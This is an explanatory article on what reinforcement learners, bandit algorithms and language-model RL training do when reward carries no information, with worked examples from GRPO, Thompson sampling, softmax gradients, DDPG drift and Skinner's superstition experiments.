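# What reinforcement learners and language models do when reward carries no information

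## When does a reward carry no information?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A learning rule then makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high reward. Programmers use this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and it is a late stage in training most large language models.

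Reinforcement learning normally relies on a reward that separates better behaviour from worse. A reward carries no information when its expected total is the same whatever the agent does, because it is always zero, always the same number, or decided by a coin toss. Training on such a reward sometimes has no effect, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a mathematical language model from the Qwen family gained 21.4 percentage points on a benchmark after training on random reward.

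### Policy, return and gradient

An agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that it chooses action a in situation s. In a maze, the situation is the agent's position and the actions are the directions it can move. For a language model, the policy is a distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and the situation never changes.

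In longer tasks reward arrives step after step, and the agent's aim is the total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, defines the return from time t as

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds.

To learn gradually, an agent needs probabilities that it can shift by small amounts. The usual device is the softmax. Each action a has an adjustable number θ_a, and

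π(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b).

The softmax function gives actions with equal numbers equal probabilities. If two actions have the numbers 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of about 0.73. A language model also ends with a softmax. The network computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities.

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the adjustable numbers so that expected reward J rises fastest. For a single decision it is

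∇J = E[ r · ∇ log π(a) ].

The learner samples an action, finds the direction that would make that action more likely, and moves its parameters that way by an amount proportional to the reward. With a softmax over a few actions, the update adds 1 − π(a) to the chosen action's logit and subtracts each other action's probability from that action's logit, with all of these amounts multiplied by the reward and a small learning rate.

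An agent whose rewards all lie near 100 would make every action it tried more likely. Practitioners therefore subtract a reference value, called the baseline, and scale the update by the difference, called the advantage. A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates, and Murphy gives a short proof that subtracting it does not change their average. The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero. The baseline multiplies this sum, so it adds nothing to the average update.

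### Every policy is optimal

Suppose the expected return is some number c under every policy. No policy then beats any other, so all of them are optimal, including the one the agent started with. J is a constant, the gradient of a constant is zero, and so the expected policy gradient is zero wherever the agent happens to be. (The converse does not hold. An agent that has already found the best policy for an ordinary reward also has a gradient of zero, but only at that spot.)

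Optimality therefore leaves the shape of the policy open. The standard measure of that shape is entropy,

H = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a),

which is highest when the policy spreads its choices evenly and zero when it always makes the same one. Over eight equally likely options it comes to log 8, or about 2.08 in natural logarithms. An agent that chooses evenly among eight options and an agent that always takes the third are as far apart on this scale as two agents can be, and under an uninformative reward they earn the same expected return. For language models, researchers often average the entropy over tokens. Mao and colleagues caution that low entropy means a model's continuations are predictable, which is no guarantee that they are right.

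An agent's policy can change even when its expected update is zero. Suppose a bandit has two arms, left and right, which both pay 1 every time. The agent starts with both arms' numbers at 0, so it is equally likely to pick either, and it uses a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline. If it picks left, left's number rises to 0.05, right's falls to −0.05, and the probability of left becomes 0.525. If it picks right, the same changes happen with the arms swapped. The two possible updates average to zero, but the agent makes only one of them, and its next choice uses the new probabilities.

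Mao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a language model under random reward. The raw gradient has zero mean, but its covariance, which describes how widely and in which directions the individual updates scatter, is nonzero and depends on the model and the prompts. They also point out that average behaviour can change even when the parameters don't change on average, because behaviour is a nonlinear function of the parameters. To leading order, this effect scales with the square of the learning rate, and it can go in either direction.

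### Zero, constant, random and absent reward

A plain policy-gradient learner with no baseline learns nothing when the reward is always zero, because each update is multiplied by the reward. Shao and colleagues checked this on a language model by setting the probability of reward to 0. The loss was constant, all the gradients were zero and the model did not change.

A constant reward of 1 has the same expected gradient as a reward of 0, but it still updates the two-armed learner above at every step. Subtracting a baseline of 1 stops the updates. So whether a constant reward changes an agent depends on its learning rule, and this alone can make two agents with identical rewards behave quite differently.

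Random reward is harder to cancel because the baseline must be set before the reward is drawn. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best baseline is 0.5, which leaves advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Each update then raises or lowers the probability of the chosen action by chance. Drift is the change in policy that builds up from these updates even though no action has a higher expected reward than another.

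A system whose training is over receives no reward and runs no learning rule that could use one. For example, a chatbot whose developers have fixed its parameters keeps the policy it had after the last training step. This is different from training on zero reward, although people sometimes call it "zero reward". A learner on zero reward still runs a learning rule, and other terms in that rule may keep changing the policy. Two common ones are an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from a fixed reference policy.

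### When a constant reward favours something

A reward can be identical at every step and still be informative if the agent's choices affect the number of steps. At +1 per step, an episode of 50 steps returns 50 and an episode of 5 steps returns 5, so the agent does better by taking longer. At −1 per step, the returns are −50 and −5, so the shorter episode is better. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, gives the general rule that adding a constant C to every reward in an episode of T steps adds T·C to the return. A positive C therefore encourages an agent in a maze to stay there.

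A "constant" reward is not strictly constant in a task that ends. Murphy treats the end of an episode as entry into a state that leads only back to itself, with reward 0. A reward of +1 per step therefore drops to 0 when the episode ends, and the agent can influence when that happens. In a task that never ends, a constant reward of C per step adds C/(1−γ) to the return of every policy, so it favours none of them.

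Discounting can produce the opposite preference. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of every episode and nothing before then. Murphy calculates that, with a discount factor of 0.99, this reward is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The agent therefore has a reason to finish sooner, even though every episode gives the same reward. So a constant reward is uninformative only if the agent cannot influence how many rewards it receives or, with discounting, when it receives them.

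This problem mostly doesn't arise with language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's finished answer and gives a single reward, usually 1 or 0, with no discount for length. A reward of +1 per token would instead favor long answers.

### Eight answers to one question

Many RLVR experiments use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which the trainer samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the group as its own baseline. For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

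A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

GRPO applies each answer's advantage to every token in that answer. If all the rewards in a group are equal, each reward minus the group mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation it is divided by. The convention is then to set every advantage to 0. Constant reward therefore gives GRPO no learning signal, whether the constant is 0, 1 or 500.

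Now suppose that one answer in eight gets a reward of 1 by chance and the other seven get 0. The mean is 0.125. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.109, so the standard deviation is 0.331. The lucky answer has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others has −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they must. Other splits work the same way:

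| Answers rewarded, out of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded answer | Advantage of each unrewarded answer | Chance of this split with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.1% |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 10.9% |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 27.3% |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 3.1% |

(The figures assume the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, state the same definition but give an upper bound on the advantage that works out at about 2.47 for eight answers. That is the value one gets by dividing by seven.)

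Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, which matters a good deal when reward is random. Rewards of 0 and 0.001 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. In any group whose rewards are not all equal, the average squared advantage is exactly 1, whether the rewards came from a checker or a coin. The coin may produce more updates. With eight answers per group, a fair coin leaves only one group in 128 without an update on average, while a checker produces no update whenever the model gets all eight answers right or all eight wrong.

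On average, though, each answer's advantage is zero. The coin gives all eight answers the same chance of reward, so their advantages have the same expected value, and since the advantages sum to zero, that value is zero. This holds for a biased coin as well as a fair one. Shao and colleagues use this to reject the explanation that random reward helps a good model because most of the answers it rewards are correct. If that is so, most of the answers it penalises are correct too. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, which is called clipping. When clipping takes effect, the expected gradient can be nonzero even though the expected advantage is zero.

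### Reward and correctness

With language models, the information people usually care about is which answers are correct. Mao and colleagues state the case of random reward as a theorem. Let X be the prompt, C the correctness of the sampled answer, and H the history of training so far. Let R be a reward that comes from a coin toss independent of the prompt, the answer and the history. Then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0.

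Here I denotes mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent given the history and prompt.

This half of the theorem is close to true by definition. According to the other half, which is more substantive, changing the definition of a correct answer does not change the distribution of training runs. Suppose we replace the answer checker with one that marks 2 + 2 = 5 as correct, and train once under each checker, from the same starting model and with the same random draws. The answers, coin tosses and updates will match at every step, because no step uses the checker.

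The condition requires every decision in training to ignore correctness, including when to stop and which run to keep. A researcher who trains eight models on coin-toss rewards and publishes the one with the best test score has used correctness to choose the model. Mao and colleagues show that picking one of N finished runs conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is three bits for eight runs. This bound does not limit the gain in score, since a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. The theorem also does not cover any labelled tests that the researcher used beforehand to choose a training recipe or a starting model.

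A model can still improve when its reward carries no information about the correct answer. A mathematical question determines its answer, so the prompt in principle contains everything needed to find it, and training can change how well the model uses the prompt even if no reward depends on the answer.

Chen and colleagues call a reward spurious if it is misaligned with the true one, and treat the coin toss as the standard example. The other spurious rewards in this literature are more informative than they look, including several that seem about as unhelpful as a coin toss.

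A format reward is 1 for any answer that contains a non-empty boxed expression, whether or not the mathematics is correct. It still carries information, because some policies receive it more often than others. It is also correlated with correctness if unfinished or rambling answers tend to lack the box.

For a majority-vote reward, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the model before training and treated the most common one as the label. This label is often right, even though no one supplies an answer key. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the pattern behind this for a small Qwen model, also with 64 samples per question. Answers the model gave often were generally correct, those it gave rarely were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either.

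*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes an inverted reward, which gives 1 for an incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one. In terms of mutual information, it is exactly as informative as the ordinary reward, though it is easily mistaken for an uninformative one. Swapping the 0s and 1s recovers the ordinary reward. If a model gets half its answers right, either reward conveys one bit per answer.

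Shao and colleagues used a milder version. They kept only the training questions on which the majority answer was wrong, used that answer as the label, and rewarded responses that matched it. They suggest two reasons this could still help. Many of the wrong labels are close to the true value, so largely sound reasoning earns the reward. Also, an answer can match a label only if the checker can extract and compare it, so the reward works partly as a format reward. Improvement from wrong labels is therefore less puzzling than improvement from rewards assigned by coin flip.

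## What does a simple learner do when every option pays the same?

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, left and right, that give exactly the same reward. The agent doesn't know this. It has only its past rewards and a learning rule designed for options that differ.

Researchers usually judge a bandit learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it collected than it would have by always taking the best option. When the options are identical, the expected regret is zero whatever the learner does. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, point out that bounds on regret therefore do not show how the learner divides its choices. That division depends on the learner's rule for choosing, and the standard rules range from strict alternation to picking one option forever.

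### Upper confidence bounds

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, gives each option a score and picks the highest. In the version that Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) analyse in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, the score of option i after t plays is

(average reward from i so far) + √(ρ log t / N_i)

where N_i is the number of times the agent has tried option i and ρ sets how strongly it explores. The second term is a bonus for being little known. If both options always pay 1, their averages are equal and the less-tried option has the larger bonus, so the agent alternates. A tie-breaking rule only decides which option goes first in each pair.

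With noisy rewards, one option can get ahead by luck. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that with two identical options, each option's share of the plays still tends to 1/2 if ρ is greater than 1. With K identical options and a large enough ρ, each share tends to 1/K. In 20,000 simulated two-option runs of 10,000 plays each, the shares formed a bell curve around 1/2.

The convergence is extremely slow. The typical distance from an even split shrinks roughly like √(log log n / log n), where n is the number of plays. That expression is 0.49 at 10,000 plays and still 0.15 at 10¹⁰⁰. The numerator comes from random fluctuations in the averages and the denominator from the bonus, so the even split depends on the bonus staying larger than the fluctuations.

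Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, show what happens when it doesn't. They study refinements of UCB that have a better guarantee on worst-case regret. One of these is MOSS, whose bonus in a run of T plays is

√( max(0, log(T / (K·N_i))) / N_i ).

If an agent chooses between two options 10,000 times and rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the random error in an option's average reward is typically about 0.02 after 2,500 tries. The UCB bonus, in the form Praharaj and Khamaru use, is then 0.086, and the MOSS bonus is 0.017. An error that lowers an option's average can therefore outweigh the MOSS bonus for a very long time.

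They prove that under MOSS and eight related rules, the shares of identical options don't settle at any fixed value. If the shares of two identical options did settle, symmetry would require each to settle at one half. But after dividing the first quarter of a run about evenly, the agent may give all the remaining plays to one option, and the probability of this doesn't approach zero as runs get longer. The instability requires noisy rewards. If both options gave a reward of exactly 1 every time, MOSS would alternate between them, as UCB does.

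### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each option's average reward. Before each play, it draws one number from each distribution and picks the option with the higher number. For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual distribution after S ones and F zeros is the Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. It starts uniform between 0 and 1 and narrows as results come in.

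Let n_L and n_R be the number of times the agent has picked left and right. Kalvit and Zeevi derive the probability that the next play goes to left:

- if both options always pay 0, it is (n_R + 1) / (n_L + n_R + 2);
- if both options always pay 1, it is (n_L + 1) / (n_L + n_R + 2).

After playing left nine times and right once, the agent picks left next with probability 2/12 in the first case and 10/12 in the second.

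We can derive these numbers by counting. After nine rewards of 1, left's draw is distributed like the largest of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and after one reward of 1, right's draw is distributed like the largest of two. Left's draw is higher if the largest of all twelve numbers is among its ten, which has probability 10/12. When the rewards are 0, each option's draw is distributed like the smallest number in its group, so left's draw is higher only if the smallest of the twelve belongs to right, which has probability 2/12.

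When every reward is 0, the agent favours whichever option it has tried less, so each option's share of plays tends to one half. When every reward is 1, it favours whichever it has tried more. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that in this second case, after any number of plays n, every count for left from 0 to n is equally likely. After 10,000 plays, for example, the agent is as likely to have picked left 37 times as 5,000 times. The long-run share of left is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its average over many runs is still one half, so an experimenter who reported only that average would miss the difference between the two cases.

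Neither reward distinguishes left from right, but they have opposite effects because the agent's starting distribution has a mean of 0.5. A reward of 1 therefore raises the agent's estimate of the option it tried, and a reward of 0 lowers it. In simulations with random rewards, Kalvit and Zeevi found that the distribution of shares flattened quickly as the chance of reward, which was the same for every option, rose above zero.

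*Thompson Sampling* (Han, 2026) studies a version of the rule that uses bell-shaped distributions, for rewards with continuous noise and any number of options. If several options tie for best, their shares of the plays tend to random values in the long run. The distribution of those values depends only on how many options tie, not on their average reward. A worse option gets a much more predictable number of plays. If its average reward is 1 lower and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it gets close to 2 log T plays in a run of T, or about 18 in a run of 10,000.

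Halder and colleagues simulated two identical options under this kind of rule, and each option's share of plays again looked uniformly distributed over 10,000 runs. They also found that multiplying the variance of each distribution by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the run restores the even split. In their simulations, this factor is about 9.7 at 10,000 plays. When the options differ, however, this change can increase regret by up to the same factor, apart from constants.

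Han proposes that, for both families of rules, the number of times an agent plays an option is predictable only if the noise in the rewards has a negligible effect on its choices. UCB's bonus and the inflated variance used by Halder and colleagues are both large enough to make the effect of noise negligible, while the MOSS bonus and ordinary Thompson sampling let noise influence the choices. Han leaves open how to extend this principle to rewards of 0 and 1. It can't apply there unchanged, because when both options always give a reward of 1, the rewards have no noise, yet the agent still plays the options unevenly because of its own random draws.

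### Linear reward-inaction

UCB and Thompson sampling keep a record of each option's results. A simpler learner, which follows the linear reward-inaction rule, stores only its choice probabilities. When a choice earns a reward, the learner raises that option's probability by a fixed fraction α of its distance from 1. When a choice earns no reward, the learner leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, trace the rule to mathematical psychology and, independently, to engineering research on learning automata.

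Let p be the probability of choosing left, and let both options always pay 1. Then

- with probability p the agent picks left, and p becomes p + α(1 − p);
- with probability 1 − p it picks right, and p becomes p − αp.

The expected change in p is

p · α(1 − p) − (1 − p) · αp = 0.

The expected next value of p always equals its present value, so p is a martingale. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 has to converge. Here p converges to 0 or 1, because every play moves it by at least α times the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it can't settle anywhere in between.

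Since the expected value of p never changes, the fraction of runs in which p ends at 1 must equal its starting value. An agent that starts with a 0.7 probability of choosing left ends up always choosing left in 70% of runs and always choosing right in the other 30%, even though both options give the same reward.

This is lock-in in the strict sense, because each choice of right reduces p by the fraction α, so p can approach 1 only if the agent eventually stops choosing right altogether. With α = 0.1 and an even start, the agent picks the same option from the first play onward in about one run in 180.

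Lamberton and colleagues prove the result for any shared chance of reward above zero. An agent rewarded by coin toss therefore locks into one option as surely as an agent that is always rewarded, but it takes longer because it learns only from rewarded plays. If the reward is always 0, p never changes.

The constant step size matters. If α is instead 1/3 on the first play, 1/4 on the second, 1/5 on the third and so on, and the agent starts even and always receives 1, the probability of choosing left is (n_L + 1) / (n_L + n_R + 2), which is exactly the Thompson sampling formula. The share of left choices then tends to a uniformly random value, and the agent keeps choosing both options. Lamberton and colleagues connect the rule to the Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws change the proportions in the urn much more than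 later ones.

### The softmax gradient rule

As in lock-in, the softmax learner from the two-armed example makes a rewarded choice more likely, moving from 0.5 to 0.525 after its first reward. Let d be left's adjustable number minus right's. With a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, however, the expected change in d is again zero, because choosing left raises d by 2α(1 − p) and choosing right lowers it by 2αp.

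This rule differs from linear reward-inaction when one option is already likely. The table shows the probability of choosing left after one more play, with α = 0.1 under both rules.

| Probability of left before the play | Reward-inaction: after left / after right | Softmax gradient: after left / after right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.525 / 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.902 / 0.883 |
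| 0.99 | 0.991 / 0.891 | 0.99002 / 0.988 |

As the softmax policy nears certainty, its steps shrink in both directions. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures this with the committal rate, which is how fast the probability of an option approaches 1 if the agent picks it on every play. For the softmax gradient with a positive reward, the probability of choosing anything else falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of plays. With α = 0.1 it is about 5/t, or half a percent after 1,000 plays. At that rate the agent would choose the other option 11 or 12 times on average between play 1,000 and play 10,000. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so the agent is certain to choose the other option eventually.

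*Small steps no more* (2025) shows more generally that a softmax gradient learner with any constant learning rate chooses at least two of its options infinitely often. The paper assumes that no two options have the same average reward, but the proof sketch for this result doesn't use that assumption. So with only two options, the learner never permanently stops choosing either one.

The quantity d is a martingale with steps of limited size, so by a standard theorem it either converges or swings without limit in both directions. It can't converge, because its steps don't shrink to zero around any fixed value of d. The agent's probability of choosing left will therefore rise above 99.9% and later fall below 0.1%, over and over, forever.

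These swings can take a long time. With α = 0.1, d typically takes about 100 plays to move by one unit when the policy is even, and about 2,500 when the probability of choosing one option is near 0.99. An experimenter who stopped after a few thousand plays could easily mistake a period of slow movement for lock-in.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that when two options tie, the softmax gradient makes one of them dominate. Their argument requires a third option that pays less, so that the tied options pay more than the policy's average. The likelier of the two then gains more from each expected update. If every option pays the same, none pays more than the average and the effect disappears.

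Permanent lock-in is possible under a related method, the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to compensate for the flatness of the softmax near 0 and 1. Choosing an option raises its number by α times the reward divided by the option's probability. With a reward of 1, the increase is at least α, so the steps never become small. During a run of identical choices, the other options' total probability falls exponentially, fast enough that the agent may never choose any of them again. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that any option can take over this way with positive probability. They assume a single best option, but the exponential rate depends only on the reward of the option the agent keeps repeating.

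### Baselines and early commitment

A baseline equal to the constant reward stops the updates. In practice, the baseline is often the average of past rewards, and there are none before the first play. If the learner starts with a baseline of 0, it makes one update, to 0.525 or 0.475, and then stays there.

A baseline that doesn't match the reward has a stronger effect. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compare baselines that are too low with baselines that are too high. If the baseline is too low, most advantages are positive and the agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action, which they call committal behaviour. If the baseline is too high, most advantages are negative and the agent becomes less likely to repeat its last action.

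In their main illustration, a natural-gradient learner chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They set the baseline 1/2 above or below the value that minimises the variance of the updates, so the variance was the same in both cases. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best option, while all 15 with the higher baseline settled on the best. Another test used two options, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Out of 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 runs settled on the option with no reward, with the most at the largest step size.

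These experiments used unequal rewards, so their results don't automatically apply when rewards are equal. For the natural gradient, the contrast between low and high baselines still holds. A low baseline can lock the policy permanently onto either option, while Mei, Dai and colleagues show that with a baseline above every reward, the policy never approaches certainty on any option and wanders forever.

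With the plain softmax gradient, the contrast nearly disappears. Suppose both options give a reward of 1, α is 0.1 and the agent currently picks left with probability 0.9. With a baseline of 0, the agent reinforces every choice it makes, so the probability of left usually rises to 0.902 and occasionally falls to 0.883. With a baseline of 2, it discourages every choice, so the probability usually falls to 0.898 and occasionally rises to 0.915. The average change in probability is about −0.0001 in both cases, and the changes in d have exactly the same variance. At small learning rates, the two agents therefore drift in almost the same way.

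Chung and colleagues report that a plain softmax learner with a negative baseline can stay near a worse option for a long time. But they also prove that it eventually converges to the better option in their two-option example.

### Starting values and ties

Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each option and choose from the estimates. After choosing option i and receiving reward r, such a learner updates

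Q_i ← Q_i + α(r − Q_i).

A greedy learner always picks the option with the highest Q. Suppose there are three options, all paying 0, and α is 0.1.

If every value starts at +1, the first option the agent chooses gives less reward than estimated, so its value falls to 0.9. The other two are still at 1, so the agent tries each of them next. Once all three are at 0.9, the cycle repeats, and the values fall to 0.81, then 0.729. The agent rotates through its options indefinitely, even though it has no instruction to explore.

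If every value starts at −1, the agent's first choice gives more reward than estimated. Its value rises to −0.9, which is now the highest, so the agent chooses it again. Its value keeps climbing towards 0, and the agent never tries the other two options, which stay at −1.

If every value starts at 0, no update changes anything and the tie-breaking rule determines every choice. An agent that breaks ties at random spreads its choices evenly. An agent that takes the first maximum in a list, as the standard function in NumPy (the most common numerical library for Python) does, picks the first option every time. It does so only because of the order in which a programmer listed the options, though an observer might well infer a preference.

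The agent's choices depend on the reward relative to its starting values. A reward of 1 has the same effect on an agent whose values start at 1 as a reward of 0 has on an agent whose values start at 0. This is also why Thompson sampling, which starts from an average estimate of 0.5, spreads its choices when the reward is 0 and concentrates them when it is 1.

Other details of the learner change how long the starting values last. If Q_i is a plain average of the rewards received, the first reward from an option replaces its starting value. An agent that starts at +1 then tries each option once and breaks ties after that, while one that starts at −1 still stays with its first choice. Designers often add a small chance of a random choice. If that chance is 10% and there are two options, an agent with a settled favourite picks it 95% of the time.

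### Skinner's pigeons

Psychologists had studied reward that doesn't depend on behaviour before any of these algorithms existed. In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) put hungry pigeons in a cage where a feeder appeared for a few seconds at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed distinct, repeated movements. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum.

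Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. A bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does it more often and is more likely to be doing it when food next arrives. The same feedback drives linear reward-inaction to certainty under constant reward. The match isn't exact, because under that rule a habit would last forever after the food stopped, whereas Skinner's birds eventually gave theirs up. One bird that had acquired a hopping step made more than 10,000 responses before it stopped.

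Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did at each moment between feedings. Early and midway through the interval, the birds did things such as turning or walking about, which differed from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them pecked.

This agreement between birds counts against accidental reinforcement, but it isn't decisive, because under linear reward-inaction a population that starts with a 95% tendency to peck would end with about 95% of its members pecking. The order of events is stronger evidence. Early in training, the birds often had their heads in the feeder opening when the food came. Pecking later displaced this behaviour, although food had seldom coincided with pecking before then. If accidental pairing with food were the cause, the behaviour that food had followed should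 have grown stronger.

Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that pigeons tend to peck when they expect food and to do the earlier activities when food is unlikely. The feedings did not depend on what the birds did, but they came at regular times, so the birds could learn when to expect them.

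## What does a neural-network agent do when no reward arrives?

A learner that keeps a table of values changes only the entry for the option it has just tried, and if every entry starts at 0, zero reward changes nothing. A neural network computes all its outputs from the same parameters, so an update for one situation also alters its outputs in others. Its weights start out random, so its first outputs are small and uneven instead of exactly zero. The network therefore has errors to correct from the first step, and correcting one can create another elsewhere.

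Many neural-network agents have two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a situation or an action, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards whatever the critic gives a higher estimate. If no reward ever arrives, the true return is zero everywhere. Any differences between the critic's estimates then come from initialization and error, but the actor still shifts towards the higher ones.

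Much of the evidence on this comes from tasks with sparse reward, in which the agent gets no reward until it does something specific. Until then, its data look the same as in a task with no reward at all, even though the sparse reward does favour some policies over others.

### The DRIFT experiment

Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, removed the reward entirely. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an actor-critic method for actions that are real numbers, such as the force on a joint. Its actor π gives a single action for each situation s. Training repeats two updates:

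- the critic moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation s′;
- the actor moves π(s) in the direction in which Q(s, a) rises, starting from its present action.

In 1D-TOY, the basic task used by Matheron and colleagues, the agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves up to 0.1 left or right at each step. Any step to the left of 0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the DRIFT variant, no step gives a reward or ends an episode. Matheron and colleagues also trained the networks on randomly sampled positions and actions, so the agent's choices did not affect its training data.

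The actor and critic networks both started with outputs close to zero. In all ten runs, each with a different random seed, the actor quickly moved to one end of its range and gave the same action, either 0.1 or −0.1, in every situation. The critic's largest value oscillated briefly and then settled.

The critic's values can grow even with no reward, because an update that raises the estimate for one input can also raise the estimates for others, including the one that is already highest. The targets alone could not raise the highest estimate, since each target is γ times an existing estimate and so never exceeds the largest one.

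Even a small slope in the critic's estimate can move the actor a long way. Suppose the critic's first estimate is 0.01·a for action a in every situation. Each actor update then increases the action until it reaches the limit of 0.1. The estimated gain is 0.001, which is entirely error. The critic may later correct this error and become flat, but its gradient is then zero, so further updates don't move the action back.

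Chance determines which way the actor drifts. In the version with reward, Matheron and colleagues found that it drifted right in about half the runs.

### When reward comes too late

Early drift can have lasting effects, even when reward is available. Matheron and colleagues restored the reward in a task that the agent can solve with one tiny step to the left. They limited episodes to 50 steps and made the agent take a random action 10% of the time. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 steps, and in every failed run the actor always moved right by 0.1.

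The 63% of agents that found the reward within the first 50 steps all succeeded. Of those that took longer, 96% succeeded, as did 87% of those that had not found it in the first 1,600 steps. These figures alone don't prove that the delay caused the failures, because an agent whose untrained actor already favors moving left finds the reward at once and doesn't need training to correct its policy.

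The mechanism is clearer from the agents that got stuck. They still found the reward now and then through their random actions, and slightly more than 0.1% of their training examples contained it. Suppose that the actor always moves right by 0.1 and that the critic has learned

Q(s, a) = 1 if s + a < 0, and 0 otherwise.

The critic's target is 1 for a rewarded step and γ Q(s′, 0.1), which is 0, for any other step. The critic already predicts both values, so it doesn't change. The actor's update depends only on the slope of Q at its own action, and that slope is 0, so the actor doesn't change either. The critic gives the correct value for a step to the left, but the actor's update doesn't compare it with the value of the actor's own action.

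Better data can't break this deadlock. When Matheron and colleagues replaced the agents' behaviour with the optimal policy after 20,000 steps, the stuck agents stayed stuck.

Half the actors drift right, but only 1% fail. The critic is a neural network and can't represent a sudden jump from 0 to 1, so it smooths the jump into a slope, which usually leads the actor back to the left. A plot of one failed run instead shows a dip in the critic's estimate between the actor's action and the rewarded ones.

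Other tasks have flat regions too. In any deterministic task that pays a reward r only at the end, an action's value is γ^N r, where N is the number of further steps to the reward. Because N is a whole number, a slightly different action usually has exactly the same value. Matheron and colleagues removed the deadlock in 1D-TOY by having the actor copy the best of 100 sampled actions instead of following the slope. This also improved results on a sparse-reward version of a simulated running task, although other failures may have contributed to the earlier poor results there.

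### Collapse to zero return

REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, does not follow a critic's slope, and without a baseline it stops changing once every return is zero.

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies how learning can lead an agent into this state. The agent bids in five auctions per episode against a rival that always bids 5. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and at the end of the episode the agent receives a payment that grows with the number of auctions it won. An agent that loses every auction has a return of exactly 0.

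The agent started with bids around 10, so it won at first. Its best bid is just above 5, right next to the bids that earn nothing, so one update that is too large can move the policy into bids with no reward. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, all three REINFORCE runs improved briefly and then collapsed to near-zero reward. Three actor-critic runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ improved much further before they collapsed, and they did not recover within the 500 rounds of training.

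A learned baseline keeps updating the agent after a collapse. If the return is 0 and the baseline's estimate is V(s), the advantage is −V(s), which is zero only if the estimate is exactly right. Kumar and colleagues note that these updates can fluctuate or cancel without leading the agent back to winning bids. A critic's errors can also help cause a collapse. Near one collapse, a bid just above 5 was worth about 15, while a losing bid was worth about 10 because the agent could still win later auctions. The critic's estimates implied values of about −5 and 0, which gave the actor an incentive to lose.

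Limiting the size of each update prevented collapse in every REINFORCE run with the same starting policy, but not in every actor-critic run. The experiments used three seeds per setting and a single simulated auction, so they provide little evidence about how common such collapses are.

### Rescaled advantages

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method that clips its updates. Most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, found this step in all four codebases they examined.

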